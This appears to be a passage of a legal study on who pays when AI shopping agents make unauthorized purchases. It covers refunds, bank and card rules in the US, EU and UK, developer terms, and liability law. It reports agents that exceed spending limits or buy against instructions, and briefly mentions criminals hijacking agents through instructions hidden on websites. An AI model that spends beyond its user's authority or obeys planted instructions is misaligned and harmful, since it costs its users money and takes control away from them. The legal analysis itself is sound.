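A user who shows that an AI agent's purchase does not bind them still has to get the money back. The seller owes a refund but may refuse to pay or may have gone out of business, so many people ask their bank or card issuer first. Banks look at whether the customer authorized the payment, and the validity of the contract usually makes no difference. The claims against the seller and the bank can therefore have different results, as the $40,000 order for office chairs shows.

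| | The bank or card issuer reverses the payment | The payment stands |
|---|---|---|
| The order binds the firm | The firm has its money back, but the seller can sue for the price | The firm has paid for chairs it must keep |
| The order does not bind the firm | The firm has its money back and must return the chairs | The firm must return the chairs and claim $40,000 from the seller |

A seller can lose a card dispute just by missing the card network's deadline for answering it. Losing the dispute does not cancel the contract, so the seller can still sue.

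If the order does not bind the firm but the payment stands, the firm can recover all its money only if the seller is able to pay. If the seller goes bankrupt and pays its creditors ten cents on the dollar, a firm that has already returned the chairs gets back $4,000 of its $40,000. English law does not give the firm priority over other creditors just because the contract was void, as the House of Lords held when a bank sued Islington over a swap. The firm should therefore try to return the chairs only in exchange for the refund, and a court can usually make each side's return conditional on the other's.

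### Undoing the chair order

Restitution means each side gives back what it received under a failed deal. The firm returns 80 chairs and the seller returns $40,000. The same principle applies whether the order was void, voidable and cancelled in time, or unauthorized and never ratified. However, a buyer can lose the right to cancel a voidable contract if it can no longer return the goods in roughly their original state. A void contract stays void even then, and a court makes up any difference in money.

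Taking the chairs back costs the seller $6,000. The usual starting point is a full refund, which leaves that cost with the seller, but a seller who acted in good faith can ask for a deduction. The House of Lords recognized this defense, called change of position, in Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale (1991). A partner in a law firm had stolen money from its client account and gambled with it at the Playboy Club in London. The court ordered the club to repay the firm but let it subtract the winnings it had paid him, because it had paid them in good faith. American law has a similar defense.

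A seller who knew about the firm's $10,000 limit can hardly use this defense, having had reason to expect a problem with the order. The defense matters more when the seller is blameless but the order still does not bind the firm, as may happen if the firm asked the agent only to compare prices. Suppose the $6,000 consists of $2,000 for the original delivery, $2,500 for collecting the chairs and $1,500 for inspecting and repacking them.

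| The court lets the seller deduct | Refund | Firm loses | Seller loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| The original delivery | $38,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| All its costs | $34,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

The second row seems most likely in England, because delivery was the seller's only expense in reliance on the payment. American courts that cancel a contract for mistake can also compensate the other party for related expenses, which could bring the refund closer to $34,000.

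The firm may also owe something for using the chairs. If staff used 20 of them for three months before any manager learned of the order, the firm might offer a fair rent of, say, $10 per chair per month, or $600. The seller might instead ask for the fall in resale value, perhaps $150 per chair, or $3,000. In Salt v Stratstone (2015), a dealer had sold a two-year-old Cadillac as "brand new." The English Court of Appeal let the buyer return the car and recover the price, although he had driven it. The dealer got no allowance for his use because it had not proved what that use was worth. If a manager learns about the chairs and lets staff keep using them, the firm has probably ratified the purchase and then owes the full price.

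If the firm wanted 20 chairs, returning the other 60 would cost about $4,500 rather than $6,000, assuming the costs are proportional. The seller would have to consent, but it has good reason to because it would keep a $10,000 sale.

### Flights, advertising and other things nobody can return

The flights in Wagman's example of the family holiday were nonrefundable. That contract term has no force if there is no contract. But an airline usually sees an ordinary booking and can rely on apparent authority, in which case its fare rules apply.

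If the booking does not bind the family, the refund may depend on when they notice it. Three weeks before departure, the airline can still resell the seats, so it has little excuse for keeping the fare. After the flight has left, the airline can argue that it changed its position by holding seats it might have sold to others, though it would have to show that somebody would have bought them. If the family takes the flight knowing what the agent did, they have accepted the deal. In the United States, a user who notices quickly may not need these arguments, because for flights booked at least a week ahead, airlines must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation within 24 hours.

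Services are harder to value. Suppose a coffee shop's AI agent buys $3,000 of advertising that the owner never authorized, and the campaign runs before she notices, bringing in $500 of extra profit. The advertising company will ask for the market price. The owner will answer that she did not request the campaign and gained $500 at most. When an innocent recipient gets a benefit she did not request, American law normally uses the measure of its value that gives the lowest amount, which favors the owner. English courts start from the market price but let recipients argue that the service was worth less to them. In both countries, the company can reply that she did request the campaign, through her software, so the amount she owes may depend on whether the AI agent counts as her tool.

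### Debit cards and bank transfers

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who pay from a bank account, including by debit card. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American retail banks, sets out the limits on consumers' losses. A consumer loses at most $50 from unauthorized transfers if they report the problem within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. After that there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

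These limits protect consumers only if the transfer counts as unauthorized. The definition, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), requires that someone other than the consumer initiated the transfer without actual authority and that the consumer received no benefit from it. The regulation excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which means a card, code or other means of access to the account. If a consumer lends a friend a debit card to buy lunch and the friend also buys a television, the consumer generally cannot recover the price of the television from the bank. The exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the friend may no longer use the card.

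The Consumer Bankers Association's paper came out of a two-day meeting in the fall of 2025 with banks, regulators, technology companies and consumer advocates. It leaves open whether a consumer who lets an AI agent into an account has "provided" an access device, and what follows if the agent exceeds its authority or an outsider takes control of it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the American law firm Goodwin, calls the legal position between users and their banks "largely settled" against users who hand over credentials.

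Goodwin is probably right about an agent that simply buys the wrong thing. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so software is not a person. If the agent is only the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, which makes it authorized. If the developer initiated the transfer through its software, the developer is a person to whom the consumer furnished the card, so the consumer still can't treat the transfer as unauthorized.

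The association's doubts are stronger when an outsider hijacks the agent. According to its paper, the exclusion does not cover a third party who obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. A criminal who gets a visiting agent to send money by hiding instructions on a website never holds the card. But the consumer can argue that the criminal initiated the transfer, had no authority and had received nothing from the consumer. That reading seems better because the exclusion is aimed at people the consumer chose to trust.

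A consumer who keeps the goods can also lose a claim, because they have then received a benefit. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, discusses an AI system that ordered 260 chicken nuggets, and asks whether a consumer could claim to have been fraudulently induced to hand over a card by the belief that the agent would not buy 260 of anything. This argument looks weak unless the developer lied about its product, because a malfunction is not fraud. Lande also notes that Regulation E lets consumers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, but a bank makes no error when it pays what the restaurant charged for 260 nuggets.

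### Credit cards

Regulation Z caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The cap does not apply if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. The card issuer has the burden of proof here as well.

Apparent authority makes this test hard for users of AI agents to meet. In Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation (1991), a company gave a pilot a card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he bought about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court made the company pay because the fuel sellers could not tell the permitted purchases from the forbidden ones. An online shop is in the same position when an agent pays with a card that its user saved for other purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" whether letting an agent shop gives it apparent authority, but Towers suggests that it usually does.

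Cardholders who profit from someone else's use of their account also have trouble disputing the charges. The association's paper cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting another person use his account. The court held that he could not call the charges unauthorized because he had benefited from the arrangement.

Goodwin explains that credit card holders can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If Geoffrey Fowler paid for his $31.43 egg delivery by credit card, he could have refused the eggs at the door and disputed the charge without arguing about Operator's authority. With a debit card, Regulation E would have given him no such ground. A panel at a banking conference in November also discussed this difference between credit and debit cards, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When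 AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

In practice the merchant bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds. Goodwin worries that consumers who merely dislike what an agent chose will claim a failure of delivery. The worry is reasonable, although consumers could do the same with things they chose themselves.

### What regulators and banks have said since

In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on consumer payments by AI agents. It thought early changes to the law were unlikely and might be unnecessary. No regulator appears to have issued such guidance since. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes both Regulation E and Regulation Z, but in July the newest announcement on its *Electronic Fund Transfers* page was from January 2025 and on a different subject. PYMNTS's *Regulators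 Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability terms for AI agents are unfair.

Banks are setting their own rules for agents' transactions. Wells Fargo changed its terms on 24 November. Its summary of the changes, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), warns that requests through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stricter wording from the agreement, which deems an agent's transactions authorized "without further verification" and requires customers to keep evidence that they have withdrawn an agent's access. Other banks restrict agents' access to accounts. Bank of America says it will do so until it has worked out who is liable for the payments (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict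 AI agents from accessing accounts*).

Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, so a bank's terms cannot reduce those rights. Wells Fargo's terms accordingly apply only "subject to applicable law or regulation." If an outsider hijacks a consumer's agent and the transfer counts as unauthorized, the new terms should make no difference. They matter more where the Act does not address an issue, and most for business accounts, which Regulation E does not cover.

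### Business transfers

If the chair firm paid by wire transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. The bank and the firm can agree on a security procedure, such as a code from a device the finance manager carries. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is generally responsible for the payment even if nobody authorized it.

The firm can avoid the loss by proving that the payment order did not come from anyone it had trusted with its payments, or from anyone who got its codes through a source it controls. A firm that gave its AI agent the codes will struggle to prove this. It may do better if the security procedure it agreed with the bank includes a limit. Suppose they agree that any transfer above $10,000 needs a second approval, and the bank sends $40,000 without one. The bank has not followed the procedure, so it would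 normally have to refund the firm unless it can show that the order was authorized under agency law. The firm should therefore agree the $10,000 limit with its bank as well as setting it for the agent.

A firm that pays by credit card is better protected than one that pays by wire, because the $50 cap on unauthorized use also covers business cards. An issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company. Apparent authority would still be a problem for the firm.

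### Consent and withdrawal in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the British regulations based on it, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Unlike Regulation E, these rules have no exception for payments made by someone to whom the payer had given a card. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. A record that somebody used the customer's card or password does not necessarily prove that the customer consented.

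A customer who breaks the bank's security rules through gross negligence may have to bear the whole loss. Banks may well argue that typing a password into an AI agent is grossly negligent. That argument will get weaker as more banks and card networks offer approved ways to connect an agent.

The directive also requires two-step approval for most online payments and ties each approval to an amount and a payee. If a shopper approves €25 for one mug, her agent cannot use that approval to spend €2,500 on 100 mugs. If the bank did not ask for two-step approval, she bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently.

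Another European rule could help users who approve purchases in advance. For payments that go through the seller, including card payments, the payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund of an *authorized* payment if the original authorization didn't state the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The legislators were thinking of hotel and car rental bills, but the rule also fits a user who tells an agent to "buy mugs when they are on sale" and gets a bill for €2,500. The bank's best argument is that the agent approved the exact amount at the checkout, but it is uncertain whether that counts as the user's own authorization.

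Consumers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they may not need to dispute the payment. The shopper with 100 mugs can return them all and order one again. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but the shopper usually pays for the return and for any loss in value if she has used the mugs. Since June 2026, EU traders have had to put a withdrawal button on their websites. The United States has no general equivalent for online sales, so American shoppers depend on each store's return policy.

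The right does not cover flights, hotel bookings for particular dates, food that spoils quickly or goods made to order, and it does not help businesses such as the chair firm. If a seller fails to tell the consumer about the right, the consumer gets up to 12 extra months to withdraw. It is unclear whether telling the consumer's AI agent is enough. A confirmation email to the consumer's own address would probably satisfy the rule, even if the agent deletes it. The Consumer Bankers Association also questions whether telling an agent is enough under American laws that require disclosures to consumers.

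### What a signed mandate can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's instructions to the agent in digitally signed "mandates", which are meant to give banks and sellers evidence of those instructions. In the version Google launched in September 2025, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" listing the items and the price. A user who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a product type and a maximum price, and the agent shops within those conditions.

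If the chair seller received a mandate with a $10,000 maximum along with the order, it could not rely on apparent authority. If the mandate had no maximum, the firm would find it very hard to deny that the agent had authority.

Mandates are weaker evidence of instructions that were never recorded in them. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one using account access that the user granted weeks earlier. The seller's records show a valid order, the developer's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's show the charge. Every record is accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. Luitel suggests giving each task a reference number that every company involved would record, and having the seller check the signed limits before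 accepting an order.

Even with a perfect record, the user could dispute the agent's judgment. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user would say that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the condition's absence from the mandate would not prove that nobody intended it. Wagman writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Luitel adds that AP2 does not specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

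A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and would direct a federal standards agency to work on ways to verify a user's authority. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the different companies' records.

The card networks have added their own requirements. Goodwin reports that Visa makes companies that provide agent payments register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep the records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it. The networks also promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions, which is more generous than the $50 cap, but this again depends on what counts as unauthorized. According to the Consumer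 Bankers Association, the disputes covered by network rules include fraud, processing errors, counterfeit goods and sellers who fail to deliver. A dispute over a purchase the agent made because it misunderstood its user doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

### When nobody can reverse the payment

A bank or card network can reverse a card payment. A cryptocurrency payment made directly on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, has no such intermediary. Once the blockchain network has confirmed the payment, only someone who holds the recipient's private key, a secret code, can send the money back.

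Suppose the chair firm's agent pays $40,000 in cryptocurrency to a fraudster who advertises chairs that do not exist. A court could declare that the firm owed nothing and that the fraudster must repay it all, but the coins would still be recorded at the fraudster's address on the ledger. To recover them, the firm has to find out who controls that address or trace the coins to a company that will obey a court order.

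Claimants can sometimes trace a payment and have it frozen. In AA v Persons Unknown (2019), hackers had locked a Canadian insurance company's computers, and the company's own insurer paid a ransom of about 109 bitcoin, then worth $950,000. Investigators traced 96 of them to an account at Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. An English judge held that bitcoin is property and froze those coins while the case continued. The case did not involve an AI agent, but the method would be the same for a payment made by one. It is slow and expensive, so it would make no sense for a $31 grocery order.

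An exchange can reverse a payment made inside it, because it keeps its customers' balances in its own records and can change them, as Quoine did with B2C2's. Stablecoins are tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze the tokens at a particular address.

The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to send payments through these newer systems because they may cost less than cards. It warns that the systems may lack the card networks' protections, and that it is uncertain how far Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency. The difference in protection is real, though the association has an interest in this warning because it represents banks that earn fees from card payments. A user can limit the risk by paying from a small prepaid balance or by using a service that holds each payment until the goods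 arrive.

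## Whether the developer has to pay

When a human agent buys something without authority, the seller or the principal can usually sue the agent for the loss. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and it has no money, so the user or the seller bears the loss unless one of them can recover it from someone else. The obvious candidate is the developer, which built the software and often runs it on its own servers.

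### The claims that software takes away

The seller's claim against a human agent goes back to Collen v Wright (1857). Wright, a land agent, agreed to lease a farm to Collen on behalf of its owner, honestly but wrongly believing he had authority to do so. Collen sued the owner, lost, and then recovered his losses from Wright's estate, including the cost of the failed lawsuit. The court held that anyone who makes a contract as an agent impliedly promises that they have authority. Lawyers call this promise the warranty of authority, and an agent can break it without being at fault. In Yonge v Toynbee (1910), solicitors had to pay the other side's costs because their client had become mentally incapable without their knowledge, which ended their authority.

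Section 6.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency contains the same rule. The agent must compensate the seller for its losses, including the benefit it expected from the deal, unless the principal ratifies the order, the agent gave notice that it was not promising that it had authority, or the seller knew that the agent lacked actual authority. The rule applies only when the order does not bind the principal, so it does not cover a seller who can hold the firm to the $40,000 chair order through apparent authority.

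If an employee had ordered the chairs and the order did not bind the firm, the seller could claim its $6,000 loss from the employee. If the order did bind the firm, the firm could claim its $12,000 loss from the employee, because agents must follow their instructions. Neither claim can be made against an AI agent. This may matter less in practice than it seems, since many employees could not pay $12,000 and employers seldom sue them for honest mistakes.

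### Could the seller sue the developer instead?

A developer gives a warranty of authority only if it claims to be contracting on the user's behalf. When an AI agent places an order on a website through the user's account, the seller sees an order from the user and hears nothing from the developer, so the developer has probably given no such warranty.

The seller has a better argument if the developer's own system sends the order and names the user as the buyer, as ChatGPT does under the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The developer could answer that it only passed on a message, like a telephone company, although its agent also chose what to buy. No court appears to have decided the point, and developers can largely avoid the question by telling merchants in their standard terms that they do not guarantee any user's authority. Merchants who want access to a popular agent's customers will probably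 accept those terms.

### What users agree to

The user, unlike the seller, normally has a contract with the developer, and that contract tends to put the risk of unwanted purchases on the user. Anthropic's consumer terms make users "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions," where "Actions" are the things its software does on a user's behalf. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic as also warning that Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended."

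On 30 September 2026, OpenAI changed its terms for Dots, the personal agents that can use ChatGPT Wallet. According to ConductAtlas's summary, users must give these agents clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor them, and are liable for the transactions the agents make for them.

The clearest effect of a clause that makes users responsible for an agent's actions is that the user, not the developer, has to deal with the seller. The user may still be able to sue the developer afterwards, because courts usually expect a company to use clear words if it wants to escape liability for its own carelessness. The warning about errors may hurt users more, since it is hard to argue that a developer promised accurate purchases after it said the opposite.

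A general warning about errors should not excuse a developer that breaks a specific promise. Suppose the developer offers a setting that requires approval for any order above $10,000. The firm switches it on, and the agent orders $40,000 worth of chairs without asking. The developer has then failed to supply a feature it advertised. Geoffrey Fowler could have made a similar argument about the eggs Operator bought without asking him, because OpenAI admitted that it should have asked.

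Even a user who proves a breach may recover little. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a user who had paid $200 a month for a year could recover at most $2,400 of a $12,000 loss. A user of a free product would be limited to $100, which would still have covered Fowler's $31.43. Caps therefore matter most for large purchases, while for small ones the trouble of making a claim is a bigger obstacle.

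Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that businesses ask vendors to compensate them for harm from unauthorized autonomous conduct. It expects vendors to respond with disclaimers, limits on damages and a requirement that a person oversee the agent. A firm that accepts the oversight requirement and then lets the agent buy unsupervised has probably given the vendor a defense. The chair firm may be too small to negotiate any changes to the contract.

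British consumers have more protection. The law firm CMS's note *AI shopping agents* explains that under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 a blanket exclusion of a provider's liability to consumers would be unfair and unenforceable, and that narrower limits generally have to be fair and transparent. A £100 cap on liability for an agent that can spend thousands might well fail that test. For business customers, English law requires only that such a limit in standard terms be reasonable, and it exempts some international contracts even from that.

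### Negligence and purely financial loss

A user could also argue that the developer was careless, for example by releasing an agent that buys without asking or by ignoring reports of earlier mistakes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks negligence may become the main ground for claims over AI agents because courts can adapt it to the facts of each case. The firm also expects standards to rise, so releasing a lightly supervised agent might look careless in a few years even if it seems reasonable today.

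Proving carelessness may be easier than showing a loss that negligence law covers, because that law mainly protects people and property, and an unwanted purchase usually harms neither. In the English case Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), workmen cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it. It could not recover the profit on four further batches that it had no power to melt, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. The chair firm's loss resembles the lost profit on those four batches, because the firm is $12,000 poorer but the chairs are in perfect condition.

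American courts have a similar restriction, the economic loss rule. In Sheen v. Wells Fargo (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a homeowner could not sue his bank in negligence for mishandling his requests to modify his loans. Because the claim arose from their contract, the court left such losses to contract law. A complaint that a developer's software mishandled a purchase looks much the same. The reasoning is persuasive when both sides had a real chance to negotiate who would bear the risk, but less so when a consumer clicked "accept" on terms the company would not have changed.

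The most useful exception covers careless false statements, and Jake Moffatt won his claim against Air Canada on that basis. Suppose the agent tells the firm's manager that the basket contains 20 chairs for $10,000, and she approves an order that is really for 80. The firm can then argue that it relied on wrong information from the developer. Under English law, a company that takes on a task for a customer can also owe a duty of care in tort alongside its contract. But a valid liability cap in the contract will normally limit both claims.

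The seller never agreed to the developer's terms, so the cap does not bind it. But it also had no dealings with the developer that would give a court a reason to protect it from a purely financial loss. If an honest seller loses $6,000 on an order that binds nobody, its negligence claim against the developer would probably fail.

### Consumer protection law

Statutes against misleading business practices can avoid this difficulty because they often cover financial losses. Most American states let consumers sue over deceptive practices. If a developer advertises that its agent always asks before buying, and knows that it often does not, a consumer who paid for an unwanted purchase has a good claim. The claim is much weaker if the agent only malfunctioned, because the developer may not have misled anyone. Some of these statutes protect only consumers, which would exclude the chair firm.

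The British rules may reach further. CMS thinks the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is broad enough to cover how providers design and run shopping agents. In its view, a provider could commit a misleading practice if its agent invents product details, misunderstands the consumer's instructions or hides that a seller paid for promotion. The practice has to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as authorizing a purchase.

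That condition is easy to apply when the agent shows a consumer wrong information and the consumer approves the order. It is harder to apply when the agent buys something by itself, because the consumer's only decision was to use the agent. CMS calls the area uncertain and untested. It also expects consumers to return most unwanted goods for a refund, which would leave the developer with little to pay for, but a consumer with a nonrefundable flight doesn't have that option.

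EU law leaves a similar gap. Busch (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that the law gives little specific guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader, for example when a malfunction makes an agent exceed its spending limit. The EU's directive on digital content gives consumers remedies for faulty software, namely a repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract, but leaves damages to national law. A shopper whose faulty agent ordered 100 mugs for €2,500 might get back a €20 subscription fee under the directive, but would have to rely on national law to recover the €2,500.

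### If the developer is the user's legal agent

A customer could recover more if a court treated the developer as the customer's legal agent. The developer would then have a duty to stay within its authority, and if it broke a customer's $10,000 limit, the customer would probably not need to prove carelessness. Stern and Greenwood would expect a court to decide whether the developer is a legal agent by looking at how the customer set up and used the AI agent and at the terms the customer accepted.

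According to Stern and Greenwood, some providers already state in their terms that they act as the customer's agent, and the trust this may create is a commercial advantage. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, but courts in the United States look at the actual relationship rather than the label, and many independent contractors, such as lawyers and brokers, are also agents. Still, a developer is an agent only if it agrees to act for the user and under the user's control. A company that sells the same software to millions of people and makes them responsible for everything the software does can plausibly say that it never agreed to that.

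Legal agents are fiduciaries because they owe a duty of loyalty, and they may not keep secret profits. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has to hand over the $1,000, even though the principal got the widgets at the agreed price. The same rule covers secret commissions. In FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners (2014), an agent that helped investors buy a hotel in Monte Carlo also took €10 million from the seller without properly telling the investors. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the investors.

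So if the developer was the firm's fiduciary and secretly took a 5% commission from the chair seller, the firm could claim the $2,000 from the developer without proving that the commission influenced the order. But in 2025 the same court refused to treat car dealers as fiduciaries when they arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. A shop's own AI agent resembles the car dealers. An independent agent that its developer advertises as working only for the user is closer to the agent in the hotel case. Even then, the developer would normally be protected if it clearly disclosed the commission and the user consented.

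A fiduciary duty claim is most promising when the developer profited from the bad purchase. It adds less when the software made a mistake, such as ordering too many chairs, because nobody was disloyal.

### Why product liability mostly misses these losses

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. In the United States, a user might argue that an agent was defective because it did not require human approval for large orders. American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). But the economic loss rule applies to product liability too, and an agent that orders too many chairs has not injured anyone or damaged other property.

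The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI that users reach through the internet, but not genuine services. To distinguish products from services, the European Law Institute would ask who chose the software for the task, who decided when to run it, who gave it instructions and who checked its output. A shopping agent that takes a consumer's instructions would probably count as a product, although nobody may be checking its output.

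That makes little difference to an unwanted purchase, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

Only human beings can claim. The Institute's paper confirms that purely financial losses are excluded, and gives the example of faulty investment software that reduces someone's savings. The chair firm's claim would fail because the firm is a company and has lost only money. A consumer with 100 mugs is a human being but has also lost only money, so that claim would fail too. A defect also normally means a lack of safety, and an agent is not unsafe just because it buys badly.

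The directive could matter when a purchase leads to physical harm. If a consumer tells an agent about a peanut allergy and it orders a meal with peanuts, the directive covers the resulting injury. The consumer would still have to show that a defect in the software caused the injury, and the developer might reply that the label on the meal listed peanuts. The case would be simpler if an agent deleted a user's family photographs while cancelling a storage subscription.

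### AB 316 and the bills in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one defense. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements would fail under this law.

AB 316 does not create a new claim, however. A user suing a developer in California still needs a ground such as breach of contract, and faces the cap and the economic loss rule. The developer can also argue that it did not cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that the user was partly to blame.

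The word "used" means the law can work against users as well. If the chair seller sued the firm, the firm could not argue in its defense that the AI agent acted by itself. It could probably still argue that the order exceeded the agent's authority and that the seller knew this, since that argument depends on what the firm allowed and what the seller could reasonably believe. It is also unclear whether an unpaid bill counts as a "harm" under the statute.

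Federal bills might go further. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. As introduced, its definition of harm appears to include financial injury, which would remove the main obstacle to recovering the cost of an unwanted purchase. The records that Senator Warner's bill would require could help a user prove what happened, but they would not determine who pays. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

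### What the European Law Institute would make suppliers owe

The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants set duties for suppliers directly. Besides letting consumers confirm or object to purchases, suppliers would, according to Busch, have to disclose conflicts of interest under article 12. Article 15 requires a supplier that learns of a problem with a trader to warn its users, according to the institute's account of its June 2025 webinar. A developer that knew a shop was taking money and sending nothing could not let its agent keep ordering there without warning users.

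The rules also make an assistant's supplier liable to third parties in some circumstances. The European Law Institute says the obligations are scaled to the size of the business. This liability can protect an innocent shop when article 22 releases a consumer from an assistant's unexpected purchase and leaves the shop with the goods. Suppose the shop takes back 99 mugs at a cost of €4 each. If it can recover the €396 from the assistant's supplier, it does not have to pay for a malfunction in software it did not choose.

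Sophia Tang objected that some of this liability may be too heavy and discourage innovation. Speakers at the webinar also discussed the opposite view, that suppliers are best placed to avoid the risk. A supplier can test its software on thousands of purchases, see complaints from all its users and add a confirmation step for everyone, whereas a shop sees one odd order and a consumer may see nothing until the parcel arrives.

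The burden on suppliers would depend on how often agents fail. Suppose each bad purchase costs a supplier $2,000. If one user in 10,000 has such a purchase each year, the supplier needs another 20 cents a year from each user to cover it. If it happens to one user in 100, the supplier needs $20, and a bad month could ruin a small developer before it had collected the money. Insurance would help a developer survive the bad month but wouldn't remove the need to charge the extra $20. The objection is therefore weak at the lower failure rate and has some force at the higher one, though one might also ask whether a product that fails so often should be allowed to spend people's money.

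Suppliers are not always best placed to prevent mistakes, either. If a user doesn't mention that the conference is in Paris, Texas, the user has more control over that mistake than any developer, because only the user knows the location. A sensible rule would make the supplier pay when the software ignores a clear instruction or limit, and make the user bear the results of a vague one. Busch, who helped write the model rules, recommends them as inspiration for EU law.

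None of this would help the chair firm, because the model rules protect only consumers. The draft terms for businesses by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner would not help it either, because they never make a platform pay, even when the buyer and the seller both use an agent it supplies.

### Who bears the chair loss

The table below shows how a successful claim against the developer would change the result for the chairs, with legal costs left out and the firm's recovery capped at $2,400.

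| The order | Loss before any claim | After a claim, with the cap | After a claim, without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds the firm | Firm $12,000 | Firm $9,600, developer $2,400 | Developer $12,000 |
| Unauthorized and never ratified, with a full refund | Seller $6,000 | Developer $6,000 | Developer $6,000 |
| Void because the seller knew of a mistake, with a full refund | Seller $6,000 | Seller $6,000, as it has no good claim | The same |
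| Rescinded, with a full refund | Seller $6,000 | Seller $6,000, as it has no obvious claim | The same |
| Rescinded, and the firm pays the seller's costs | Firm $6,000 | Firm $3,600, developer $2,400 | Developer $6,000 |

In the second row, the seller relies on the warranty of authority, and the cap makes no difference because the seller never agreed to it. The warranty does not help in the third and fourth rows if the agent had authority and the order failed for another reason.

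The developer could also dispute the $12,000 in the first row. People who suffer a loss must take reasonable steps to reduce it, and the firm might have persuaded the seller to take the chairs back for $8,000. If a court thought the firm should have tried, it would award no more than $8,000.

For now, the column showing losses before any claim is the realistic one in most cases. The firm's best claim is for breach of a specific promise about spending limits, but suing to recover $2,400 would probably cost more than it brought in.

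## Would reversibility make developers build more careful agents?

Lawsuits rarely make developers pay for what their AI agents buy, but contract law might still influence developers indirectly. If users could undo every purchase their agents made without authority, sellers would lose money on careless agents and might stop dealing with them. Developers would then have to build more careful agents to keep their customers. The argument has five premises:

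1. If unauthorized acts do not bind users, counterparties bear the loss.
2. Counterparties then demand proof of authority or refuse to deal with AI agents.
3. That demand reaches developers.
4. Developers can prevent unauthorized acts more cheaply than anyone else.
5. Users can undo enough of these acts for the threat to matter.

"Reversibility" here means any rule that releases the user, whether the order is void, voidable or simply not binding.

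The threat of reversal cannot deter the software itself. Desai and Riedl point out that a program does not care about penalties as a person does, and *Liability for Robots I*, an economic study of accidents involving automated technology, starts from the same observation. A legal rule can make AI agents more careful only by giving some person or company a reason to improve or restrain them.

### The least-cost avoider

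Economists who study accidents often recommend putting a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, Rasmusen (2004) applied this principle to contracts that human agents make by mistake.

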